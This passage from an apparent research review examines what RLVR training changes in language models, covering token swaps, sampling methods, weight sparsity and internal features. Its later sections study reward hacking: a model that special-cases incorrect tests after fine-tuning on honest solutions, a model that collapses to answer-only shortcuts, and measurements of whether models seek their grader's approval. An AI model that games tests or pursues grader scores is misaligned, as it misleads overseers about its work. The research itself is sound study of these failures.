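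Zhang and colleagues examined the hybrid's 38 correct responses to problems that the base model never solved in 16 attempts. Ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7% of the swapped tokens, and opening and pause words only 2.1%. A change of wording can redirect the rest of a response, but many of these swaps may have had no effect on the answer. Because the hybrid makes all the swaps together, the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

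### Keeping the base model's variety

The hybrid's results are also relevant to why trained models lose their lead over base models when given many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero.

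Zhang and colleagues also tried generating a random 92% of responses entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model. This mixture matched the hybrid's pass@1 but solved only 61.45% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, so the hybrid's advantage depends on combining the models within a response. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more computation. Still, it is evidently possible to keep most of the trained model's better choices while preserving more of the base model's variety than the trained model does.

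### Sharpening the base model without training

If RLVR only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce a similar gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling, which draws a response $y$ with a probability proportional to a power of its original probability:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

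They set $\alpha$ to 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no training, verifier or trained model.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token choice separately, whereas power sampling takes account of where each choice leads. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and always continues in the same way, while the second has 60% and splits evenly among three continuations, each with an overall probability of 20%. With $\alpha$ at 2, power sampling weights the first opening by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second by $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it favours the first. An equivalent reduction in temperature weights them by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it favours the second, even though each of the second's continuations is less likely than the first's.

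Computing the weights exactly would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du instead build a response in blocks and repeatedly revise the text so far. Each revision picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version using a rule based on the base model's probabilities. With ten revisions per block, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

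On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training, but the low temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of the apparent benefit again comes from a starting score that is easy to improve, since one worked example in the prompt had raised it about as much as power sampling did.

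Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains when they compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, where the trained model scored 84.4%. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME. On the 2024 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with power sampling, about the same as when it always took the most likely token. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with power sampling on both years' problems.

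The method seems to work less well on the longer AIME solutions. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable responses may also favour repetition. The test also raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens but kept ten revisions for each of 16 blocks, so each block was probably revised less thoroughly. A longer run might do better, but in this test, making likely responses more likely explains much less of the gain on these AIME problems than the trained model's choices do.

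### Training only at decision points

Swaps compare finished models, so they can't show which tokens the training needed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* by changing the training update. They first measured the entropy at more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. High-entropy tokens, such as "suppose", "since" and "however", often introduced a new step or a change of direction. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

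They then trained three models with DAPO, using either every token or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Leaving out the other 80% did not harm the smallest model and appeared to help the larger two. The largest difference, 11 points, equals about three questions on a 30-question test. Qwen3-8B did much worse when trained on only the lower 80%. These results are stronger evidence that decision points matter than a comparison of where two finished models differ.

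Wang and colleagues found that entropy rose most where it was already high. Their recipe sets a higher upper clipping limit, which tends to keep entropy up. A model trained this way can shift probability towards better branches at a decision point while still spreading it among several of them.

Akgül and colleagues turned the same idea into a cheaper training method, ReasonMaxxer. The base model writes 20 rollouts for each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 problems with both right and wrong rollouts. At high-entropy positions, the update makes tokens from correct rollouts more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. At other positions, it penalises drift from the base model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.1% on six mathematics tests before this training and 47.2% after it. Two versions trained by conventional RLVR averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. The researchers put the cost of their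 training at about $5, compared with $600 and $6,300 for the RLVR versions.

The researchers describe ReasonMaxxer as free of reinforcement learning, which is true only in the narrow sense that it generates its rollouts once instead of sampling from the model as it changes. It still uses a verifier's rewards and computes advantages in the same way as GRPO. Without the penalty for wrong rollouts, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 39.8% on MATH-500 instead of 50.2%. The results therefore show that a little reward-based training can improve a model substantially, but leave open whether a model could improve as much without any information about correctness.

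Some of the comparisons also start from low baselines. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.4% on MATH-500 before training and 67.4% after ReasonMaxxer, but the untrained model had scored 64.3% in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The conventionally trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 2.1% on AIME 2024, below the base model's 8.3%, which suggests that the prompt or the answer extraction did not suit the trained model.

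### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which the trained model supplies only the kind of step to take next, rather than words as in the hybrids above. They used the trained model's internal activity to sort sentences from its solutions into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they learned a vector that nudges the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. When the two models disagree about the next token, a classifier uses the trained model's internal activity to pick a category, and the base model generates the token with the matching vector added.

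For four models trained by RLVR, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests while steering the base model at 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models fine-tuned on another model's solutions, they recovered an average of 11%. In the two pairs tested, choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base models perform worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas fine-tuning on another model's solutions changes the skills.

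The share of the gain recovered varied widely between models. The two smallest recovered 83 to 107% of the gain on the two sets of MATH problems, but the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49 to 60%. The rest of their gain could come from new skills or from choices too subtle for a handful of categories to capture. The vectors also contain some information about the trained model's wording, because the researchers optimised them to predict its next tokens. The hybrid's results are therefore good evidence that timing matters, but they don't establish that timing is all these models learned.

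### Whether few changed tokens mean little was learned

The subtitle of Akgül and colleagues' paper calls the effect of reinforcement learning "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". The evidence supports the first half of that description better than the second, because the share of tokens that differ measures how often two models make different choices, not how much a model has to learn to choose well. A student who can check for double counting when told to, but never thinks to do it, still has something to learn. The failure of the "Wait" rules suggests that a model has to take account of the solution so far when choosing tokens, and in the most successful hybrids a trained model did this at every step.

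A series of individually plausible choices can produce a response that the base model would almost never write. The AIME hybrid borrowed about 250 tokens per response. Suppose only ten of them mattered, and the base model would have made each of those ten choices 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would make all ten in about one attempt in 170,000, even if each token was its second choice. A token's place in the base model's top five is therefore weak evidence that the base model was likely to produce the full solution.

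The base model has a better chance than that on most of these AIME problems. It solved about as many of them in 256 attempts as the trained model did, so on this test the training mainly made good choices more reliable. The improvement extended to problems outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME questions from the training set, and training still raised accuracy on those two years from 8.9% to 15.6%. This is learning in the ordinary sense, even if it draws on knowledge the base model already had. ReasonMaxxer's low cost and the finding that a small adapter can hold most of the change suggest that this kind of learning is easy for these models.

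Choosing a better branch helps only if the model can follow it. In another problem from Zhang and colleagues, four points on a hyperbola form a rhombus, and the response assumes that the diagonals lie along the axes. The trained model's token "Wait" leads the hybrid to correctly question that assumption, but the response then keeps it and gives the wrong answer. The base model, the hybrid and the trained model each failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

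## Which weights and internal features the training changes

Comparing tokens shows where a trained model's output differs from its base model's, but not what changed inside the model. Researchers have looked for that change in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in the internal activity they produce. Weights are easier to compare, because anyone with both models can subtract one set of weights from the other.

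### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that, across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. The share of weights left unchanged, 70% to 95%, is called the update sparsity. It was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps straight after pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, sparsity was only 6% to 15%.

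These figures depend on how large a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very small weight could therefore double, from 0.000001 to 0.000002, and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

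| Algorithm and trained model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, Eurus-7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| PPO, Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME, Eurus-2-7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath-7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| ORPO, Mistral ORPO alpha | 53.2% | 50.4% |

Under the tighter tolerance, training changed between 12% and 50% of the weights. Zhu and colleagues studied a newer set of models and counted any difference in a weight's value as a change. They found that RLVR changed 8% to 64% of the weights, compared with 81.2% to 99.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The two highest RLVR figures belong to the ProRL models, whose training was unusually long and varied.

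Sparse updates also occur without verifiable rewards. Four of the seven algorithms (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) learn from examples of preferred and rejected responses and need no verifier. A sparse update therefore doesn't show that a model learned from checked answers.

### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that different runs change the same weights more often than expected by chance. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, so by chance, 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60.5%. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

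The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is probably wrong. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and have a 60% chance of changing in any run, while the other half are large and have a 10% chance. Each run then changes 35% of the weights, but two completely independent runs overlap by

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}{0.35} \approx 53\%$$

Starting from the same model can thus give two runs an overlap well above the simple baseline, even if they learn nothing in common. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fall on small weights more often than expected by chance.

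Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that change is enough to match full training. They completed a normal run, noted which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and trained again with all the other weights frozen. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the fully trained one 69.8%. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% over five tests and the fully trained one 40.3%. Freezing the other weights did no visible harm, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

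A stronger claim is that training all the weights and training only those that change in a full run produce nearly the same model. In the PRIME experiment, 90.5% of the weights matched to within 0.00001. But if a run changes about 20% of the weights, freezing the rest guarantees that 80% match, so only about half of the trained weights did. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that test is easy to pass because, at the learning rate in these runs, a weight would need about 200 updates in the same direction to move that far. Many weights in the untrained model might also match the trained ones this closely.

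### Sparse but nearly full-rank

A sparse update may sound like a simple one, but the number of changed weights and the rank of an update measure different things. A model stores its weights in large matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that no combination of the others can produce them. Consider two possible updates to a matrix of 16 weights:

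$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Update $A$ changes only four weights but has the highest possible rank, 4, because no row can be built from the others. Update $B$ changes all 16 weights but has rank 1, because every row is the same. Real updates look more like $A$. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks, the average rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. The changes were also spread fairly evenly across the layers.

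However, rank doesn't measure how large the changes are. If three of the ones in $A$ were 0.001 instead, its rank would still be 4, although almost all of the change would be in one row. An update can therefore have nearly full rank while a part of it with much lower rank produces most of the improvement.

### Why many stored weights stay the same

Part of the explanation is how computers store the weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. The next value above 0.0156 is about 0.00012 higher. If training adds less than half that amount to a weight of 0.0156, the result rounds back to 0.0156.

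Suppose each update raises a weight by 0.000001, about the most a typical RLVR learning rate allows. If the software adds up these increases in a more precise copy of the weight, the stored value changes only when the total passes the halfway point to the next value its format can represent.

| Stored weight | Distance to the next value up | Updates before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
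| 0.00098 | 0.0000076 | about 4 |
| 0.0156 | 0.00012 | about 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.0020 | about 980 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | about 3,900 |

If the software keeps no precise copy of a weight, rounding erases each small update immediately and the weight never changes. The table may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no change in the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside a model. These weights usually start at 1, so they need a much larger update than most others before a change shows.

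Whether a weight's stored value changes also depends on how consistent the direction of its updates is. In one training recipe, Zhu and colleagues used 1,200 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. Updates in the same direction could move a weight by 0.0012 over that run, but updates in random directions would typically move it by no more than about 0.000035. The stored value of a 0.0156 weight would change in the first case but usually not in the second. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected under this explanation.

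In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the storage format explained the sparsity by repeating their training in float32, which has much finer gaps between values than bfloat16. The models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse at all. Most of the weights that appear unchanged in published models have therefore probably received changes too small for bfloat16 to represent.

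Rounding can also make a low-rank update look high-rank. Suppose training adds 0.00005 to all 16 weights in the small matrix, an update shaped like $B$. If the diagonal weights are about 0.003 and the others about 0.02, only the diagonal weights change after rounding, so the stored update looks like $A$. Rounding can't fully explain the high ranks, though, because Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates from every algorithm they tried.

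The storage format doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning changes many more weights than reinforcement learning, since both use the same format. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on responses that it wrote itself or that closely resemble its own, so its predictions need little adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct responses left about 91% of its weights unchanged. In one model, DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. Removing both the penalty for drifting from a reference model and the limit on gradient size barely affected the share of unchanged weights, which was 68.8% instead of 69.8%.

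This is reasonable evidence that the source of the text matters, but some of the comparisons use published models that may also differ in learning rate and training length. Supervised fine-tuning commonly uses a higher learning rate, which by itself would make more changes visible. All three causes most likely contribute. Training on a model's own responses with small steps changes most weights only slightly, and bfloat16 then hides many of those changes.

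Zhu and colleagues argue that storage hides small changes but does not determine where larger ones occur. They attribute the locations to the structure the weights acquire in pre-training, which they say steers updates away from each matrix's strongest directions. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different sets of weights frozen. After 320 steps, training all the weights gave an average of 57.4% on four mathematics tests. Training only the half most closely tied to the strongest directions gave 53.8%, and training the other half gave 55.4%. Training 74% of the weights, chosen using their theory, gave 56.2%, compared with 55.3% for a random selection of the same size. The choice of weights seems to have a small effect.

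### Small adapters that match full training

If the useful part of an update is simple, a much smaller set of numbers should be able to hold it. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, tests this by freezing the original matrix $W$ and adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 for $W$ has 262,144 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many, and an adapter of rank 1 has 8,192. The product $BA$ generally changes every entry of $W$, so the update is dense and low-rank, whereas researchers find sparse, high-rank updates after full training.

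Akgül and colleagues used adapters to copy models trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained model wrote solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems, and the researchers trained a rank-32 adapter on the base model to reproduce the RL-trained model's next-token probabilities. The adapters were attached only to the attention matrices and had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. All four adapters matched the accuracy of the models they copied on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

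This shows that a small adapter can hold the improvement, but not that reinforcement learning could find it by training so few weights. The adapter learned from the trained model's probabilities at every token, which carry far more information than one reward per response. The models also matched in accuracy on only two tests, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

Experiments that train adapters with rewards from the start fill part of this gap. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found in a 2025 report, cited by Zhu and colleagues, that even rank-1 adapters can match full reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information. The main runs in *Spurious Rewards* used 1,024 responses at each of 300 steps, so the verifier supplied at most about 307,000 bits, or 38 kilobytes, about which answers were right.

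Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary adapters with PiSSA, a version that starts from each weight matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA brought no clear benefit, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier than training with ordinary adapters. These results fit their view that reinforcement learning works best away from those directions, although the adapter runs lasted only 200 steps.

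### What changed weights say about behaviour

A list of changed weights shows which stored numbers differ and by how much, which can help engineers save memory or decide which parts of a model to examine. It doesn't identify the behaviour that training reinforced, because very different sets of changes can produce the same behaviour. For example, full training in bfloat16 gives a sparse update, full training in float32 gives a dense one, and training an adapter gives a dense update of low rank, yet all three can reach about the same accuracy.

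In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then trained it. They compared the weights that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run, and found that the overlap fell to chance level in the two rearranged layers but stayed high in the others. Which weights training changes therefore depends on how a model's computation is arranged, even when the computation is identical.

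The size of the weight changes is not a reliable guide to their effects either. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's outputs on the digit task accounted for 96%. This was a toy network, and the output measure accounted for 71% in their language-model experiments. Even so, a model with few changed weights may have lost some of its old abilities.

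To link weights to behaviour, researchers have to change the weights and test the model again, as Yan and colleagues did when they restored a few layers to look for memorised answers. Researchers can also study internal activity, which can show what information a model has available as it works through a problem.

### Detecting errors at 13 points in training

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examined whether training improves a model's internal representation of mistakes. The study used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, from steps 200 to 2,600 of RLVR, on GSM8K. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

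The researchers planted a mistake in an early step of the model's correct solutions, such as adding 3 to one of the numbers, and had the model write the rest. At each point in training, they fitted a simple classifier (a probe) to detect the mistake from the model's internal activity at a later step that depended on the wrong number. They scored the probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen flawed solution as more likely to contain a mistake than a sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

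For the added-3 mistakes, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, with no clear trend and an uncertainty of about ±0.044. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers also trained probes to tell early versions of the model from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 during the reasoning steps. Training over this period seems to have changed the model's activity around the answer much more than its activity during the reasoning steps.

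Bangera and Gupta's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that RLVR makes a model use its best thinking more often without changing the thinking itself. Their first saved version had already had 200 steps of RLVR, and in other experiments much of the gain came within the first 150. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the period they studied, so there may have been little internal change to find. In a follow-up with more examples, the probes averaged 0.983 at the best layer, which left almost no room for improvement.

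A probe also shows only that a model represents some information, not that the model uses it. Training could teach the model to act on signs of a mistake that it already represented, and the probe's score would stay the same. That would fit Venhoff and colleagues' view that RLVR teaches a model when to use its skills.

The study's evidence on coverage is weaker than it looks. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and Bangera and Gupta describe this rise as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The test apparently used 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems.

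### Features that grew during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found more internal change in a different model at earlier training steps. The study examined 29 saved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from step 2 to step 58 of GRPO. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activity at each token as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in this case 24,576. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as equals signs or words that introduce a conclusion. This autoencoder was designed to favour features that stay stable across neighbouring tokens.

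The researchers scored each feature by how strongly it was associated with a fixed list of reasoning words. For feature $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^-}$$

Here $\mu_i^+$ is the feature's average activity on reasoning words and $\mu_i^-$ is its average activity on other words. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the feature responds to many groups of reasoning words, and $\alpha$ sets how much $H_i$ counts.

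Many features with positive scores early in training became stronger. Another 13 had scores that began near zero and rose steadily. Of these, one responded to the phrase "The final answer is", one to the start of a structured solution, one to "we can write" before a new equation, and one to words such as "test" and "using". The researchers argue that training built these 13 features from scratch, which they treat as direct evidence that RLVR creates new reasoning behaviour.

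The paper says that the 13 features were barely active at first, but its curves can't establish this. They show the score rather than activity, and an active feature can score zero. Suppose a feature with $H_i = 1$ supplies 0.10% of all activity on reasoning words and 0.10% on other words. Its score is zero, but if its shares shift to 0.15% and 0.05%, the score becomes positive, although the feature was active all along.

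The way the researchers found these features adds further doubt. They fitted the autoencoder to the fully trained model, so it may describe that model's activity better than that of the early versions. Searching 24,576 features for ones that start low and end high will also turn up some by chance. Some of the 13 may reflect little more than a preferred wording or answer format. A base model can write the phrase "we can write" even if none of the features in this set responds to it in that model.

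The same study compared training on three sets of problems, which the untrained model had solved in none, some or all of eight attempts. Thirty-five features rose only with training on the never-solved problems, four only with the sometimes-solved ones, and five only with the always-solved ones. A few of the 35 responded to words such as "implies" and "assume", but the researchers think most of the rest are statistical artefacts. Training on the never-solved problems also weakened more existing features than the other two sets did, and gave the lowest average test score.

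Some of that harm came from rewarded shortcuts. In one run, the model earned a reward on a geometry problem by writing only the answer, 40, and then trained repeatedly on that single problem. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Researchers could detect this habit from response length and test scores without looking inside the model.

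The researchers built the features into the training to check whether they are useful. They gave more weight to tokens followed by larger changes in the reasoning features, and used the features as a substitute reward when the responses in a group were all right or all wrong. The resulting model averaged 38.4% on five tests, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. More than three-quarters of that lead came from two extra questions on the 30-question AIME. A more direct test would be to switch off the 13 features in the trained model and measure which of its new behaviours disappear.

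## Tests of which behaviour or goal a reward reinforced

A reward can favour one behaviour over another only if the two earn different rewards in training. If they earn the same reward, a higher score shows that the model learned something that passes the check, but not which behaviour it learned. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

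### Two strategies that earn the same reward

Suppose a model can solve its training problems either by deriving the answer soundly or by recognising a familiar pattern and recalling the answer that usually goes with it. Each strategy succeeds on 90% of the training problems. On new problems, derivation succeeds 85% of the time and recall 20%.

When 90% of rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.3. A correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.1/0.3, or +0.33, and a wrong one gets −0.9/0.3, or −3. The average advantage is the same for both strategies:

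$$0.9 \times 0.33 + 0.1 \times (-3) \approx 0$$

Training therefore doesn't consistently favour either strategy. How often the trained model uses each one depends on the base model's tendencies and on which rollouts happened to succeed. Training accuracy doesn't measure how often the model uses each strategy.

| Share of responses that use derivation | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
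|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 33% |

The tie is unlikely to last, because training also makes each strategy more accurate. If the model sees the same problems many times, recall might reach 99% accuracy while derivation reaches 93%. The reward then favours recall, even though the verifier has made no marking errors.

Different goals can also lead to the same rewarded action. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reward as strengthening whichever internal patterns led to the rewarded action. One pattern might promote actions that the model predicts will help the user, and another might promote those it predicts will score well. If both lead to the same correct program, both get the same credit.

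*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete log of prompts, responses, rewards, parameters and gradients can't distinguish real solutions from exploits if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so if a different set of the accepted responses were correct but the verdicts were the same, training would produce the same log. Checking the solutions by hand adds another source of information, as does testing the model on problems where the different things it might have learned would lead to different answers.

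### A strategy that gave way on harder problems

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built a task in which the model's strategy is visible in its response. The model receives a target output and the code of a function that transforms a string of digits, and must find several inputs that produce the target. One function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, wrapping round from the last digit to the first. For the target 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work. A model can derive them by solving $|a-b| = 2$, or guess complete strings and check each one.

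The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 steps on 18 such functions. The targets had four to six digits, and the model had to give two inputs for each. The verifier ran the function on every submitted input, so it could accept any valid answer. The tests used functions the model had not trained on. A second language model classified each response by whether the model had derived its answer or guessed, and agreed with the researchers' labels on 96 of 100 responses.

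On new functions of the same difficulty, the trained model scored 91–92% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It still scored above 80% when asked for three to six inputs instead of two. But on three harder tests, it used derivation less than half the time. On the hardest, which used functions that change the length of the string, it scored 6%. In most of its failures, the model kept guessing until it reached the length limit.

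Inspecting the model's work on ordinary test problems would not have revealed this, because the model usually chose the better strategy on them. The model may choose its strategy very early. On the harder problems, a simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal activity better than chance before the model had written any reasoning.

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that use one-to-one functions, for which each target has only one valid input. The verifier's rule stays the same, but guessing earns much less reward on the new problems, which widens the gap in reward between the two strategies. With a five-digit target, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the valid input. If a many-to-one function has 200 valid inputs for its target, a guess is 200 times as likely to work.

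Wen and colleagues had already shown how a reward for the answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Pang and Wang trace that credit to individual steps. If $p(s_t)$ is the chance that the model eventually succeeds from the text $s_t$ it has so far, then the ideal advantage for the next token is

$$A_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

A step that rules out thousands of inputs raises the chance of success more than a step that rejects a single guess. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but with large groups its average update points in the same direction as one that uses each token's own advantage, $A_t$.

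The researchers trained each version three times. The table shows the results on the hardest test.

| Training problems | Accuracy | Responses that use derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one functions only | 5.3% ± 1.0 | 48.3% ± 2.4 |
| Half many-to-one, half one-to-one | 21.7% ± 3.5 | 93.3% ± 1.8 |

The model used derivation nearly twice as often, and its accuracy quadrupled. If derivation had kept the same success rate, its greater use would have raised accuracy only to about 10%. The one-to-one problems therefore probably made the model better at derivation as well as more likely to try it, but it still failed on most of these problems. When three-quarters of the training problems were one-to-one, the model used derivation even more often but made more mistakes doing it, and its accuracy was lower than with an even split.

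Adding the same number of extra many-to-one functions didn't help, so greater variety does not explain the improvement. The main weakness is that the result comes from one base model, chosen because the task suited it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps. The researchers left both models out of the main comparison, so nobody knows how common this kind of failure is.

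### Right answers reached with suspect reasoning

In RLVR, an update reinforces a response's reasoning along with its answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from responses whose final answers were all honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

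They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions, and 28% of its responses were hacks. They then generated ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions, which left 146. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these solutions with the original instruction in place, and another with the instruction removed.

The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest solutions. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind. Half of the 146 responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. This suggests that training without the instruction taught the model to bring up the tests unprompted, and that thinking about them sometimes led it to hack.

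Another possibility is that the responses carried hidden statistical traces of the instruction that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up. The researchers therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 responses. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so traces specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the full explanation.

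Readers of the post questioned whether all the labels were right. Azarbal replied that a manual search had found two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed, and that the final set excluded them. The researchers also did not train a copy on the code alone, which is a more serious gap. If the reasoning causes the hacking, most of the effect should disappear in that copy.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and its effect depends on changing the prompt between generating the responses and training on them. RLVR normally uses the same prompt for both. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today, but their result shows that accurate labels on final answers are not enough to determine what a model learns from the responses.

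### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In ordinary training, a model that aims to satisfy its grader (the program or model that scores its responses) can look just like one that aims to do what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers models that seek a high score for its own sake as well as those that seek it for some further purpose.

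One copy of a model was fine-tuned on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In these documents, the grader prefers Python code that builds lists in a compact notation, and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy was fine-tuned on documents with the preferences reversed. Both sets describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, so neither copy has an example to imitate.

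The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the model assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted a coding style after learning that European law required it, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

The measure compares how often the two copies use the style in question:

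$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

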